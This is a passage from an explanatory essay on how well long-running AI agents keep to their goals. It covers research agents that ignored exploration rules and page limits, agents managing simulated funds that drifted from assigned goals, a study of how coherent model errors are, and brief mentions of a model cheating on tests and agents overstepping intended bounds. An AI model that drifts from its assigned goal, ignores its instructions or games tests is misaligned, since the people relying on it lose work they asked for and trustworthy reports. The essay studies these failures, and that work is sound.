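The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It used its remaining 110 hours to write a paper arguing that no such method would work. One of the original authors called this conclusion a huge leap from a few unsuccessful attempts.

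Before the agents submitted, a copy of the model reviewed their work over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents backtracked on individual experiments but never on the choice of project. They also ran small experiments when they had the resources to do more, like the models that measured each block once when they could have measured it nine times. In both cases, more thorough work would probably have improved the result. It is less clear here that the agents could have done better if they had tried, because nobody knows whether they could have found a good answer.

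Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. This agent found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in similar ways. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and began to scale up a candidate solution only after most of the money was gone. That left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that some of their own team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, which could have influenced the design. The agents had to submit a paper, so they may have written up a negative result that a person would have abandoned. But the scores were not borderline, and the papers also failed the automatic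 reviews.

An earlier agent with similar software had built and released an iPhone app without help. That job also took many steps, but it was much clearer what counted as a working app. The comparison suggests that these agents do worse when they have to judge for themselves whether the work is good enough and whether to start again, and that length alone doesn't explain their failures.

### Do agents keep to one goal?

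An agent may be competent at every stage of a long task and still end up doing something other than what it was told. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied this with four models from 2024. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and had a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks suited that goal and others suited a rival one, such as profit. The measure of drift was

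GD = φ_b − φ_e

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal. The subscript b refers to a run without pressure and e to the run under test. An agent that invested 80% of its money correctly without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. The researchers counted negative values as 0.

In one experiment, an agent running a fund received news about more successful competitors and emails from people who wanted the fund to change direction, but nobody ordered the agent to change. Agents told to maximise profit drifted a long way towards cutting emissions, with drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 trading periods. Those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Most of the drift disappeared when the instructions added that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal.

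Some of this drift may not have been a failure. A human fund manager who ignored every complaint from investors would be a poor employee, and the messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or honesty, which developers train into models. A firmer instruction had a large effect, which suggests that the drift came partly from ambiguity about how strictly to follow the original one.

The same excuse is less plausible for another experiment, in which the agent had to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then return to its original goal. Its instructions were to sell the high-emission stocks at that point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always managed this, even after 64 trading periods and more than 90,000 tokens, and its drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 periods. All of the models were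 more likely to fail to sell the old stocks than to buy more of them.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was generally much smaller, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They then filled the phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies. The agents that had drifted most in the original experiment now tended to have the most trouble returning to their goal. Arike and colleagues conclude that agents copy the behaviour in their own record. They call the evidence only suggestive, and most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. But their conclusion agrees with what Sinha and colleagues found when they put errors into a model's history.

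Records inherited from another agent may affect an agent's behavior. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued a run that GPT-4o mini had begun, its purchases drifted from its goal for the first time. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up with newer models, argues that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goal. This matters in practice for a shop owner who replaces one agent with another and hands over the old one's records.

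The research agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues drifted in a milder sense. They kept to their question for six days but gradually stopped following their instructions. They acknowledged the rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Both of the papers they wrote exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the best reviewing tool it had. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the software lost the instructions when it condensed earlier text to make room.

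### Consistent or erratic failures

When an agent fails, it may be pursuing the wrong goal consistently or not pursuing any goal consistently. The difference matters for safety, because a capable system with a stable wrong goal could do much more damage than one that makes unrelated mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separated the two by giving models the same task many times. They divided the error into two parts,

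error = bias² + variance

where bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. They call variance divided by total error the model's incoherence.

Two models can be wrong equally often but differ in incoherence, the share of their error that comes from variance. On a question with four options, where A is correct, one model might answer A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. Using squared differences between probabilities, its bias² is 0.72 and its variance is 0.48, so its incoherence is 0.48 / 1.20, or 40%. Another model might also answer A 40% of the time but divide its wrong answers equally among B, C and D. Because its errors are more spread out, its bias² is 0.48 and its variance is 0.72, which makes its incoherence 60%.

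Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. The difficulty of the questions doesn't seem to fully explain this, because errors were also more incoherent in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, although the two groups had similar accuracy.

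Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. As the Qwen3 models grew, their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so they seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

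These results are some evidence against expecting every advanced system to pursue a single goal relentlessly. They don't show that stronger models become more erratic overall, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If bias falls by 90% and variance by 50%, the model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but its incoherence rises. Averaging several answers reduced variance, though Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impossible in the real world, where an agent can't undo an action and try it again. An agent that can check its work may get a similar benefit.

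The measure also requires a known right answer, so Hägele and colleagues couldn't apply it fully to open-ended goals. An agent that cheats on a test in five different ways would have a stable aim even though its outputs varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating looks more like that than like random error. Agents in a July 2026 evaluation likewise pursued their objective well beyond its intended bounds. The study by Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and its results aren't a good reason to assume that newer agents' failures will be harmless confusion.

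### Ngo's prediction

Ngo predicted in 2021 that an agent trained on tasks lasting a few hours or days would forget what it was doing over a week or a month. The early Vending-Bench runs fit this prediction fairly well, as does the office shop, where the agent kept returning to a policy it had given up. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also fit, since they suggest that memory is a separate requirement that a strong model doesn't automatically meet.

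Forgetting explains the research agents' failures less well. After six days they had retained their question but lost the rules for working on it. They made their worst decisions on the first day, when forgetting can't have been much of a problem. In these runs, poor judgement about evidence did at least as much harm as a lack of long-term memory.

Ngo also imagined an agent that had to remember things by itself, whereas present agents write notes, consult files and start fresh copies of themselves. If such an agent works coherently for a month, the software around the model is part of the reason. These studies also don't establish how long the models' training tasks were. A fair test would take a model trained only on tasks of up to four hours, for example, and compare its work on tasks of forty and four hundred hours, with and without the notes and files.
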